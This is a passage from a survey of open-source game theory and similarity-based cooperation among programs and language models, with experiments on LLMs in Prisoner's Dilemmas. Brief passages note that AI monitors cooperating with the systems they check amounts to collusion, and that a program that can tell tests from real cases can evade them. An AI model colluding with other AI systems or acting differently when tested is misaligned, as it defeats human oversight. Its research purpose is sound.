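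Rice's theorem still applies, so these programs can't correctly classify every opponent. A FairBot that finds no proof defects, and will sometimes defect against a program that would have cooperated. No program is best against every opponent, either. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, which FairBot and PrudentBot don't do. Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents in general will cooperate, since their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need impossibly long searches.

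### Provers with limited time

The original FairBot can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search through proofs of any length. Critch's version stops searching after it has checked every proof of at most k characters. The earlier argument doesn't apply directly to this version, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists without limiting its length.

Critch therefore proves a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose one can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. For proof systems designed to be easy to check, "fast enough" means that f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the number of digits in k.

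Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other. A proof of p(k) within k characters would make both cooperate, so the condition holds with f(k) = k, which grows much faster than the number of digits in k. Two FairBots therefore cooperate if their limit is large enough. If the limit is too small for any proof, both defect, even though they are exact copies.

Critch extends the result to programs that aren't copies. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and if it searches further when the opponent's code is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate if their search limits are large enough, even if those limits differ.

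Thinking longer helps these programs cooperate. In the example with the digits of π, the seller lost her correlation once she computed the answer. FairBot has no such correlation to lose, because it cooperates on the basis of what it learns about its opponent.

Critch thinks this is a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, after each has proved what the other will print. No program that prints "defect" can get FairBot to cooperate, because FairBot would find no proof that the program cooperates. But if one of the two FairBots printed "defect" instead, this would have no causal effect on the other, so it looks as if it could gain by defecting. A causal decision theorist can reply that the programmer made the decision when she submitted the code, and that submitting FairBot was the right choice on causal grounds.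 Critch and the causal decision theorist then disagree only about a program that could reconsider after it was submitted, which FairBot can't do.

### Cooperation by simulation

Some opponents are hard to analyse with proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though one can still run it.

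Oesterheld had found a way to do this without an endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. If two such programs meet, A may simulate B, which simulates A, and so on, but eventually one simulated program cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does every program above it in the chain. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

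An unconditional defector can exploit the program only 5% of the time. Suppose, as before, that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other G. If B always defects, A cooperates with probability ε. If B always cooperates, A does too. B therefore gains (1 − ε)G − 1 by cooperating rather than defecting, which is positive if 1 − ε exceeds 1/G. An evidential decision theorist likewise needs C to exceed 1/G to favor cooperating. Here, though, A's choice depends on B's because A runs B's code, so B has a causal reason to cooperate.

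With three players the method fails, because each program has to simulate two others. At a small ε, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow forever. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help. If A sees B defect in a simulation, A can't tell whom to punish, because B may have defected unprovoked or may have been punishing the third player for defecting further down the chain.

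Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes the number of levels of simulation in advance, and each simulated program receives a shortened version that leaves it fewer levels. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game, in which each can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds. They can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives every player more than the others could limit her to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reproduce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing code.

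### Seeing only part of the other program

The seller will rarely have B's complete code, and may know only which vendor wrote it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of case. Each program usually receives the other's code, but in this paper it receives a belief, which is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The belief can identify the opponent exactly, be the same whatever the opponent is, or fall somewhere in between. An intermediate belief might be based on how the opponent answered a few test questions, or on the fact that both programs belong to the same family of models.

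Information about similarity helps sustain cooperation only if it distinguishes programs that cooperate from those that don't. Suppose B receives the same belief whether A is a FairBot or an unconditional defector. B must then treat the two alike, so A's programmer can gain 1 by replacing the FairBot with the defector. Cooperation therefore can't be an equilibrium, however much else the belief reveals about A.

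In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged in a model of evolution where successful programs become more common. The researchers regard this partly as a warning, because when one AI system is supposed to check another, cooperation between them may be collusion against the people who rely on the check.

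In their paper, they also wrote out a specific proof system for programs like Critch's and used the proof checker Lean to verify the older theorems, including the one for two FairBots with limited searches.

### An agent unsure of its own algorithm

An agent that cannot read or simulate other agents' code has to infer whether they are like it. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe an idealised agent that does this, the *embedded Bayesian agent*. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own choices as coming from outside that environment. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and is uncertain which algorithm it runs.

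Suppose A is such an agent, facing B in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A gives an 80% chance to B's running the same algorithm as A, and a 20% chance to B's being unrelated. In either case it thinks each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. When A considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had just seen itself take that action:

| Universe | Before deciding | If A cooperates | If A defects |
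|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 45% | 90% | 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Only B cooperates | 5% | 0 | 10% |
| Both defect | 45% | 0 | 90% |

B cooperates with probability 90% if A cooperates and 10% if A defects, so C is 0.8. A thus treats its own deliberation as evidence about similar agents, as an evidential decision theorist would. A causal planner with the same beliefs would update on what it observes but not on its own actions. It would expect B to cooperate with probability 50% whatever it does, and would defect.

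The embedded agent is logically omniscient but avoids one consequence of omniscience. It knows exactly what every candidate universe predicts, but not which universe it is in. Its uncertainty differs from that of the seller who had the code for the digit of π but hadn't run it. The model also requires A to give every action a nonzero probability. If A were certain to cooperate, it could not work out what to expect from defecting.

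A can learn C from experience, so it doesn't need to be given a similarity score. Suppose A initially assigns a 20% probability to B running the same algorithm, and the two then act alike in five separate games. If unrelated agents would match half the time, that probability rises to 89%, and C rises with it.

Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason to expect similarity before seeing any evidence. Their most general agent uses a prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Once one agent has been described, a second agent like it adds little to the description, so universes with similar agents get extra weight. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents.

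That is weaker than it sounds. If it takes 10 bits to specify "another of the same", a copy gets a weight of about one in a thousand. Each unrelated agent with a 1,000-bit description gets far less, but there are so many that together they could easily outweigh the copy. Shared information also doesn't always favour cooperation, because a program that does the opposite of A also has a short description once A has been described, and C is −1 against that program.

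### Embedded equilibrium

Two exact copies that both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma aren't in Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting if the other's strategy stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues build on work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to define two alternatives to Nash equilibrium that don't assume fixed strategies.

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and about how its choices correlate with those of others.
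- In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response when one takes into account how similar the agents really are.

Cooperation between exact copies can be an equilibrium of both kinds, because each copy takes into account that if it defected, its twin would defect too.

Embedded Bayesian agents provably come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each gives some initial probability to the universe it is in. This condition, known as a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet. Agent A's list of candidate universes must include one with agent B's true policy, but B's policy depends on what B believes about A. If A adds B's policy to its list, A's own policy may change, so B has to revise its list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress with an idealised predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

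In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026), Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues propose embedded equilibrium as a replacement for Nash equilibrium when the players are AI models that predict their own actions along with everything else. They developed it to explain why such models had settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

Getting from the subjective equilibrium to the objective one requires further conditions, as the case of an unconditional cooperator shows. Suppose A and B have cooperated in every game so far. B may be A's twin, who would defect if A did, or B may always cooperate. Both hypotheses predict the record perfectly, so A can't use it to decide between them. If A's prior strongly favoured the twin hypothesis, A will go on cooperating. If B in fact always cooperates, A could do better by defecting, but it will never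 find this out because it never defects.

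## How much similarity is needed for cooperation

The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe learn from experience how closely other agents' choices follow their own. They must still decide whether that link is strong enough to justify cooperating. An evidential reasoner should cooperate if the dependence between the players' choices, C, multiplied by the benefit she gives the other player is greater than what she gives up by cooperating. If she gives up 1 to give the other player G, C must exceed 1/G.

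The similarity needed for cooperation therefore depends on G. If G is 1.25, C must be above 0.8, which few agents other than near-copies would reach. If G is 2, C only has to be above 0.5. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold, because the cost and the benefit grow by the same factor.

The rule assumes that cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does, which isn't true of the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter to his friends. There, defecting earns $2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates ($5 instead of $3), but only $1 more if the other player defects ($1 instead of nothing). Suppose C is 0.4. If the other player cooperates 40% of the time when she cooperates and never when she defects, cooperating is worth $1.20 on average and defecting $1, so she should cooperate. If those rates are 100% and 60%, C is still 0.4, but cooperating is worth $3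 and defecting $3.40, so she should defect. With payoffs like these, she needs to know how often the other player cooperates, as well as C.

### Difference games

The simple rule takes C as given. Oesterheld and colleagues study a setting where information about how alike two agents are links their actions. In a difference game, two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Each policy receives a difference signal, a number indicating how different the two policies are, and chooses its action based only on that number.

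In the main example, a policy is a single threshold. An agent cooperates if its signal is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise. The signal is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. Suppose Ann submits agent A with a threshold of 1/2, and Ben submits agent B with a threshold of 3/4. The gap is 1/4, so A cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. B cooperates if its error is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

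If G is 3, each principal would do better by matching the other's threshold. Ann expects 3 × 1/2 − 1/4 = 1.25. If she raised her threshold to 3/4, both agents would cooperate with probability 3/4 and she would expect 1.5. Ben expects only 3 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0.25, and would expect 1 if he lowered his threshold to 1/2.

If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. If Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect a little, the gap becomes 0.1. A then cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, and B only if its error is at most 0.9. Ann gains 0.2 because A cooperates less often, but loses 0.3 because B does too. Lowering the threshold further makes her worse off, and below 0.5 A never cooperates while B's cooperation keeps falling. Raising it above 1 doesn't help, since A already cooperates every time and the new gap only makes B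 cooperate less. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

A's cooperation falls twice as fast as B's because lowering the threshold makes A stricter and also makes B look less like A. Ann is therefore deterred only if G is at least 2. The simple rule gives the same figure with C = 1/2, since B's cooperation falls by half a unit for every unit that A's falls. When G is below 2, this signal supports only mutual defection, although an evidential reasoner facing an exact copy would cooperate at any G above 1. Cooperation in this game depends on how steeply the other agent's cooperation falls as one's own policy moves away from that agent's policy.

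Thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium, but so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. Ann and Ben could therefore get stuck at 0.5, with both agents cooperating half the time. It is also an equilibrium for both thresholds to be zero or less, in which case the agents always defect.

The size of the noise doesn't matter, but the shape of its distribution does. If the error runs up to 10 instead of 1, thresholds of 10 work just as well. But a normally distributed error has no upper limit, so no finite threshold guarantees cooperation. If G is 2, the shared threshold can't be higher than the most likely error, so the agents cooperate at most half the time.

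Without noise, cooperation is brittle. If both thresholds are 1, Ann can switch to 0.4. The gap of 0.6 is above A's threshold but below B's, so A defects while B still cooperates. Only thresholds of exactly zero are safe, and agents with those thresholds cooperate only with an exact match, as CliqueBot does. With errors of up to 1, by contrast, lowering Ann's threshold by 0.01 reduces A's cooperation from 100% to 98% and B's to 99%. The commenter asked for this kind of smoothness in 2018.

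### Which signals support which outcomes

If someone can design the signal freely, it can support almost any outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies can be an equilibrium outcome under some signal exactly when each player gets at least her minimax payoff, which is the most she could get if the other player tried to minimize her payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is the payoff from mutual defection. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Programs that read each other's full source code can sustain the same set of outcomes.

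For a given target outcome, the proof has each principal submit a policy that plays its part in that outcome if the signal is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. The signal is 0 if both principals submit these policies and 1 otherwise. A principal who deviates therefore gets at most her minimax payoff. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax payoff, because she could always guarantee herself that much by ignoring the signal.

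The signal in this argument need not measure similarity. For example, if G is 2, some signal supports an equilibrium in which A always cooperates and B cooperates only two-thirds of the time. In the proof's construction, the signal is 0 when these two unlike policies meet, but 1 when A's policy meets a copy of itself, so it identifies one particular pair of policies. The folk theorem therefore shows which equilibria a single reliable bit can support, whatever the bit measures. A signal that never changes leaves only the equilibria of the original game. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every signal, because an agent that ignores the signal and defects gives the other no reason to cooperate.

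A uniqueness theorem excludes such passwords by putting conditions on the signal and the game:

- The game is the same for both players, and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. Paying 1 to give G fits this description.
- No policy produces low readings more often than an exact copy does.
- The signal treats the two players alike and the two policies alike.
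- High readings are uninformative, in the sense that a principal can always find a policy that plays whatever strategy she likes while looking about as different as possible.

Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they cooperate with the same probability. The proof relies mainly on the fact that a principal who was getting less could often gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players cooperate fully or find the best equilibrium.

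Oesterheld and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong without the conditions. In one game, players who cooperate must also settle who gets a bonus of 3 and who gets 1. Similarity leads them to cooperate but doesn't determine who gets the larger bonus. In another, high readings are informative, and a principal can use similarity as a threat. Her policy acts selfishly and treats any agent that resembles it even worse, so the other principal does best by submitting an agent that gives way. A lopsided signal also produces unequal payoffs. Suppose Ben's agent occasionally misreads an exact copy as different and defects, while Ann's always reads it correctly. Both principals submit the same policy, but Ben gets more than Ann because his agent has poorer information.

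The signal must also concentrate on situations that actually arise. Oesterheld and colleagues consider richer policies that can set a separate probability of cooperating for every reading. The signal averages the gap between two such policies over all readings from 0 to some limit K, and then adds an error of up to ε. Two copies only ever see readings between 0 and ε. Ann can therefore have her agent defect more on just those readings, and if K is large the average hardly moves. Suppose the agents' cooperation falls in a straight line from certainty at a reading of 0 to nothing at a reading of *a*. This is an equilibrium only if

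G ≥ 1 + *a*K/ε.

When ε is 0.1 and *a* is 0.2, G must be at least 2 if K is 0.5 and at least 11 if K is 5. The altered copy of the purchasing program could exploit an average over all orders in the same way.

### Learning to cooperate with similar agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether simple machine learning could find these equilibria when cooperating is a complicated task. In their high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma, an action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and the closer a player's function is to the first, the more she cooperates. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Each policy was a neural network with about 9,000 parameters, and the difference signal was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise.

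The networks took turns improving their payoffs against each other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. No run gave both players more than −5. Cooperating with similar agents helps an agent only if the other agent does it too, and a randomly initialised network doesn't, so the best reply to it is to defect.

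In another 28 runs, the experimenters first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate at low readings and defect at high ones. When the pretrained networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs reached a partly cooperative outcome. The average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as one would expect from the uniqueness theorem. To check whether the partly cooperative outcomes were equilibria, the experimenters made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of those runs, none of the changes improved the altered network's payoff.

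Since the pretraining already rewards cooperation with copies, the experiment mainly shows that such cooperation can partly survive selfish training. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. A different method, in which each learner anticipates how its own changes will affect the other's learning, sometimes produced cooperation without pretraining, but it often failed when the experimenters changed only the random starting point.

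### b-similarity equilibrium

Difference games don't specify what an agent should do if it knows only that it is, say, 70% similar to another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proposes an equilibrium concept for this case in symmetric games, where every player has the same options and payoffs. In this concept, b is the probability a player assigns to another player changing strategy in the same way if she changes hers.

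Suppose everyone plays strategy s, and one player considers switching to s′. In a Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the others stay with s. In a b-similarity equilibrium, she assumes that each of them independently switches to s′ with probability b. Everyone playing s is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch raises her expected payoff on that assumption.

If b is 0, nobody follows her and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, everybody follows her, so she compares only outcomes in which all players use the same strategy, and an equilibrium must be the best of these. Hofstadter's superrational players reason this way.

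The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, with 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. When both players cooperate, a player who switches to defection gets 1 if the other follows, which happens with probability b, and 3 if not, for an average of 3 − 2b. Staying gives her 2, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. When both defect, a player who switches to cooperation gets 2 if the other follows and 0 if not, for an average of 2b. Staying gives her 1, so mutual defection is stable only if b is at most 1/2. Full cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and full defection is the only one when b is below 1/2.

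This agrees with the simple rule. Cooperating here costs 1 and gives the other player 2, and C equals b because "the other follows me with probability b". If the benefit rises to 5 or 10, the threshold falls to 1/5 or 1/10.

The switch can also be gradual. Under the same definition, but with Hofstadter's payoffs, where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, players always defect up to b = 1/4 and always cooperate from b = 2/3. In between, they cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is two-thirds at b = 1/2.

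In some games, no equilibrium exists at intermediate values of b. Suppose two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If their prices are equal, each earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If b is below 1/2, a seller gains by undercutting any shared price above $2 by a dollar, because the rival probably won't follow. If b is above 2/5, a seller gains by raising her price from a shared $2 to $5, because the rival follows often enough. No shared price is therefore stable when b is between 2/5 and 1/2.

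More players can make cooperation harder. Let R be the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proves that a player's payoff in a b-similarity equilibrium falls short of the best symmetric outcome by at most

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of players. The power appears because all n − 1 of the others follow her with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and the proof assumes the worst whenever they don't. This is a guarantee, and many games do better. In a public goods game, for instance, each player can contribute one unit to a pool, which the organiser multiplies by 1.5 and shares out equally. Partial cooperation helps there, so the b needed for everyone to contribute levels off below 2/3:

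| Players | Largest possible shortfall at b = 0.95 | b needed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% of R | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10% of R | 0.50 |
| 10 | 37% of R | 0.63 |
| 20 | 62% of R | 0.65 |

Bob Wolf's button game requires much more similarity. If all twenty players are pushing, refraining is worthwhile for one of them only if b is above about 0.89, by the same arithmetic that gave the 11% limit on doubt.

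### The causal objection

Economists reached the same formula by modelling moral preferences. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) recounts that in 2013 Alger and Weibull introduced *homo moralis*, an agent with a degree of morality between 0 and 1. In the many-player version, given in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), she values a strategy by the payoff she would expect if every other player independently switched to it with probability equal to her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she does what would be best for her if everyone did it. In a symmetric game, a b-similarity equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium among *homo moralis* agents with degree of morality b.

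The degree of morality of *Homo moralis* describes what she cares about, so she doesn't have to believe that anyone will follow her. Alger and Weibull proved that evolution leads to a degree of morality equal to the assortativity of matching, which is how much more often agents meet their own kind than they would by chance. If agents meet at random, evolution favours the selfish agent.

Using b as a belief is harder to justify than using it as a moral concern. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out that this kind of moral concern has a similar mathematical effect to magical thinking, the psychologists' term for falsely believing that one's action influences the opponent's. A causal decision theorist would object that b-similarity involves the same false belief. If b reflects only a correlation, she defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma however high b is.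 *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* accepts this and offers b-similarity mainly as a description of how some agents decide, without settling whether they decide well.

Difference games avoid the objection as CliqueBot does, because a principal's choice of policy causally affects what the other agent reads. This also explains why similarity never rules out mutual defection in a difference game, while in a b-similarity equilibrium it does so once b is high enough. If Ben has submitted an agent that always defects, nothing Ann submits will change that, whereas a player who trusts b expects the other player's decision to change along with hers.

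As with FairBot, a causal decision theorist can justify submitting such a policy, but the equilibrium holds only if the agent can't reconsider after it sees its similarity reading. Two buyers who trained from the same manual don't meet this condition, because either can always decide not to follow the manual.

### Who certifies the signal

Every result so far assumes that the similarity reading is reported honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it could come from a mediator who wants the players to cooperate, or that the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base. A shared code base is weaker evidence than it looks, since adding one line to a copy can make it defect.

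One such hidden change is to swap a FairBot for an unconditional defector that looks the same to the other program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can make their programs take any action without changing what the other observes, every pure equilibrium produces a pure Nash equilibrium of the original game. For example, if B knows only how A behaved on certain test inputs, A's programmer can change what A does on all the others. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if A can't tell the real case from a test.

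Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues ran a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight programs, giving each program a signal that removed some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. The information needed depended on this probability threshold. With a threshold of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when a signal based on behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. With a threshold of 50%, a behavioural signal had to remove only 14%, and a signal based on the programs' code only 7%. When programs required certainty, the signal had to identify the opponent exactly.

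These figures are for one small library of programs, and they depend on one answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs. If the other answer is correct, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no single sharp threshold.

A signal with no connection to an agent's policy can't support cooperation in equilibrium, however prominent it is. Suppose each principal submits a policy along with a tag from 1 to 100, and each policy sees only the other's tag. If agents with tag 7 cooperated with one another, a principal could submit tag 7 with a policy that always defects. Both agents therefore defect in every equilibrium. Simulated populations still maintain some cooperation through tags, because cooperation keeps moving from one tag to another. A few agents with the same tag happen to cooperate and prosper. Defectors with that tag then take over, but by then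 cooperation may have started under another tag.

Biologists discuss a "green beard" gene, which gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to anyone else who has one. By assumption, nobody without the gene can grow the beard, so imitation is impossible. Such a gene could spread, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the reason is different from the reason for cooperation in a difference game. Helping another carrier spreads the gene even if that carrier can't return the favour, whereas a principal in a difference game has no reason to let its agent give if the agent can never receive.

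*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* warns that a similarity score without evidence behind it may be just a "persuasive label". But an imperfect signal can still be enough for cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to look like an exact copy and succeed with probability m. If both agents use the threshold that gives full cooperation, a principal who switches to an agent that always defects gains 1 by not cooperating but loses G whenever the faking fails, for an average loss of (1 − m)G. Cooperation can survive if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which means 1 − m must be at least 1/G. With G at 3, faking can succeed up to two-thirds of the time.

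## Experiments on similarity and cooperation in language models

Language models are a good test case because many AI agents already run on the same model or on models with overlapping training data. Experimenters can also give them the same decision thousands of times and compare the answers.

### Responses to a similarity score

In the main experiment of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the paper's b-similarity example. Beforehand, the experimenters gave each model a made-up similarity score between 0% and 100%. They told the model that the score measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, that both agents could see the score, and that each was trying to maximise its own points. They sampled each decision ten times.

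When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores changed this for most of the models:

| Model | Response as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | moves from always defecting to always cooperating, which it reaches between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects |
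| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most at 80%, in 70% of cases, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o | randomises throughout, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

Ten samples are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely, but Haiku's fall from 70% to 0% is probably too large to be chance. Its written reasoning suggests a cause. In one answer at 100%, Haiku argued that defection is the dominant action, that the other player reasons identically, and that both will therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini gave the same argument. Both models accepted Hofstadter's premise that identical reasoners reach the same answer, but they assumed that the usual argument for defecting already determined that answer. If so, greater similarity only makes mutual defection more certain.

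The phrase "60% similar" is also ambiguous. The first prompt told models only that they were X% similar to their opponent, and they interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways, including as a likeness of style or values and as a correlation between answers. The final wording reduced the confusion, but models still differed over what the other agent does when it doesn't match them. Most often they assumed that it defects. In that case the score equals the dependence, C, and cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. A few answers assumed that it does the opposite of what the model does. In that case the score is an agreement rate, C is twice the score minus 1, and cooperating is better only when the score is above 75%. A score of 60% therefore favours cooperation under the first assumption and defection under the second.

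Several results suggest that the models were calculating their own advantage. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten made no real difference, as the theory predicts. When the experimenters raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating almost fully at scores between 10% and 30%. Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation also became sharper when the experimenters let it reason for longer. A separate model classified the written reasoning, labelling nearly all of it as self-interested and hardly any as concerned with the players' combined payoff.

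Other results don't fit this explanation. Some models behaved differently when the experimenters described the score as a difference, even though 10% different means the same as 90% similar. With that wording, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Haiku always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they were told only that a score existed and was unavailable. In a three-player public goods game, where the theoretical threshold is again 50%, DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never contributed.

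### Scores from benchmarks and from the models' own judgements

An invented score can show how a model responds to similarity, but practical use requires a measured one. The experimenters gave five of the models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering personality, moral dilemmas, Newcomb-like problems and expert knowledge. They based one set of similarity scores on how often two models gave the same answer. For another set, they showed each model a second model's answers, explanations, or both, and asked how similar the two models were. The judging model didn't see its own answers.

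Nearly all the scores fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on *Humanity's Last Exam*, the expert benchmark, which is so hard that models often give wrong answers, and not necessarily the same ones. The models still judged themselves highly similar on that benchmark. Their judgements varied more with which model was judging than with the benchmark or the model being judged.

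A high agreement rate can also overstate how similar two models are, because two models that answered at random would agree on about 49% of the moral dilemmas, 34% of the Newcomb-like problems and 25% of the personality questions. An agreement rate of 75% on the moral dilemmas is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The experimenters then had the models play each other, with these scores as their only information about similarity. Mutual defection gives an average payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2:

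| Source of the score | Average payoff with agreement rates | Average payoff with the models' own judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last column gives the judgements based on both answers and explanations. In the last row, the same models went from almost complete defection to substantial cooperation only because the experimenters computed the score differently.

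Similarity scores can still produce cooperation comparable to that from other methods. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares several of these methods on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. Models scored 0.07 with no help, 0.59 with repeated play, and 0.80 with contracts that let them pay each other for cooperating. Agreement on the moral or personality questions gives about 0.72 on the same scale, although the two sets of experiments used somewhat different models.

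### Responding to a label

To test whether models can tell evidence from a mere label, the experimenters repeated the original experiment but told the models which benchmark the score came from. One benchmark was a questionnaire about career interests, with questions such as how much the respondent would like to drive a bus. Another was the similarity experiment itself, which compares what two models would do in this game. The experimenters expected the second to matter far more than the first and asked the models to think hard about how relevant each benchmark was, but the choice of benchmark made little difference.

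Other scores came from coin tosses and die rolls. An external process tossed a coin repeatedly for each agent, and the score was the share of tosses on which the two sequences matched, so it contained no information about either agent. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Gemini and Haiku responded to random scores much as they did to the others. GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual, which was the right response to noise but doesn't show that it recognised the scores as noise.

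People also respond to irrelevant similarities. Burger and colleagues found in 2004 that people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

Cooperating because of a high random score is a mistake that is easy to exploit, though it can look harmless when both models make it, because both then do well. If Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini both see a score of 90%, Gemini cooperates and gets nothing, while GPT defects and gets 3. Using a real benchmark doesn't necessarily prevent this. GPT's scores with the other models were also above 60% outside the expert benchmark, although GPT never cooperates and most of the others do at high scores. As with the altered copy of the purchasing program, agreement on most questions is weak evidence of agreement on the decision that matters.

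### Shared reasoning and shared identity

A model might cooperate with a copy because it recognises itself, or because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a repeated public goods game against three copies of themselves. Models changed how much they contributed when told that they were playing against their own model, identified by name, instead of another AI agent. This result is compatible with either explanation.

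In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos separated the effect of identity from that of expected correlation. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven frontier models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Apparent self-recognition therefore worked through expected correlation, and identity added nothing. In effect, the models treated a correlated stranger as the participant who invented AlienDT thought an agent should. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could have worked out the correlation themselves, which is the harder task in practice.

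Cuhel and colleagues also tried to predict each model's behaviour in new scenarios from its choices in only five to ten others. Their method accounted for about half of the variation on average, and 70% at best. An observer like the seller may therefore be able to predict a good deal from a short record of B's own conduct. But the same instruction to be "rational" changed the behaviour of different model families in opposite directions, so she shouldn't assume that two models with similar records will react the same way when the terms change.

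Meulemans and colleagues use their embedded Bayesian agent to explain stable cooperation among agents that planned optimally and had to infer similarity from behavior. Some agents received the complete record of their earlier interactions with each other, while others received records of how each had played against the same preset opponents.

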